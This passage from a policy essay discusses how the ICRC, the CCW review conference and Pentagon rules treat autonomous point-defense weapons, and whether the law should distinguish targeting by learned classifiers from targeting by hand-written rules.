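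The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, called this draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. It would cover weapons "designed or used" in that way, so a gun station built to fire automatically at people would be illegal even if its owners kept that mode off.

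The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. An earlier version of the draft contained this restriction, but the experts removed it. The ICRC argues that such targets are much less likely to turn out to be civilian when struck, and lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples.

Small drones do not fit this restriction well. A Shahed is military by nature, but a store-bought quadcopter is a civilian product that becomes a target through its use. A lawyer could argue that a quadcopter carrying a grenade has become a munition, but a classifier that returns only "drone" does not distinguish it from a photographer's quadcopter of the same model. Applied strictly, the restriction would allow automatic fire at missiles and purpose-built attack drones but not at many of the drones that now threaten tanks.

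### No treaty mandate in November

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, because the 128 parties decide by consensus. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

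Accounts differ on how much Russia is to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block to Russia. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names both countries in the title but reports that it was Russia that refused to accept the word "negotiate".

The parties agreed instead that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

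For at least the next two years, point defenses will probably have neither an international exemption nor international rules of their own. The general law of armed conflict will apply to them, as will each government's decisions in its own weapon reviews.

### Should the method of recognition matter in law?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. That law applies equally to every technology, a principle the Geneva draft affirms. On this view, users must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and a speed limit and a neural network are equally acceptable ways to do so if both work.

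A rule against learned software could do harm. A base might have to rely on a loosened speed limit and fire at a thousand gulls when a classifier would fire at ten. Software written by people can also misidentify targets, as when Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles contributed to the loss of the British Tornado. The rule would be hard to enforce too, since Rafael does not disclose which parts of Trophy use trained networks.

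The opposing view is based on the user's duty to limit a weapon's effects, which requires knowing what the weapon will do. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The scope of that prohibition depends on what "sufficiently" means. If users must be able to read the rules a weapon uses to select targets, almost no neural network could be used for this. If they only need to foresee the results, a gun with a classifier would be allowed on an empty stretch of sea but might be prohibited beside a busy helicopter base.

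The ICRC's older work gives another reason to examine the method. In a paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2016) defended a definition broad enough to include some existing weapons, so that governments could study what makes those weapons acceptable. If readable rules are part of what makes Phalanx acceptable, a gun that no longer uses them should not automatically keep its legal status.

Existing law is a poor guide mainly because it depends on someone checking the effects, and the American exemption removes one of the checks. Banning a method would be too blunt, but the Pentagon could close the gap with a small change to its own directive, extending the rule on changed algorithms to weapons that are now exempt. The rule would apply when a learned label becomes the only protection for objects that written limits used to exclude. Senior review would then be required for a classifier that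 lets a gun fire at slow objects, but not for one that can only veto shots.

The main drawback would be delay, during which more drones would get through. But the directive already lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.
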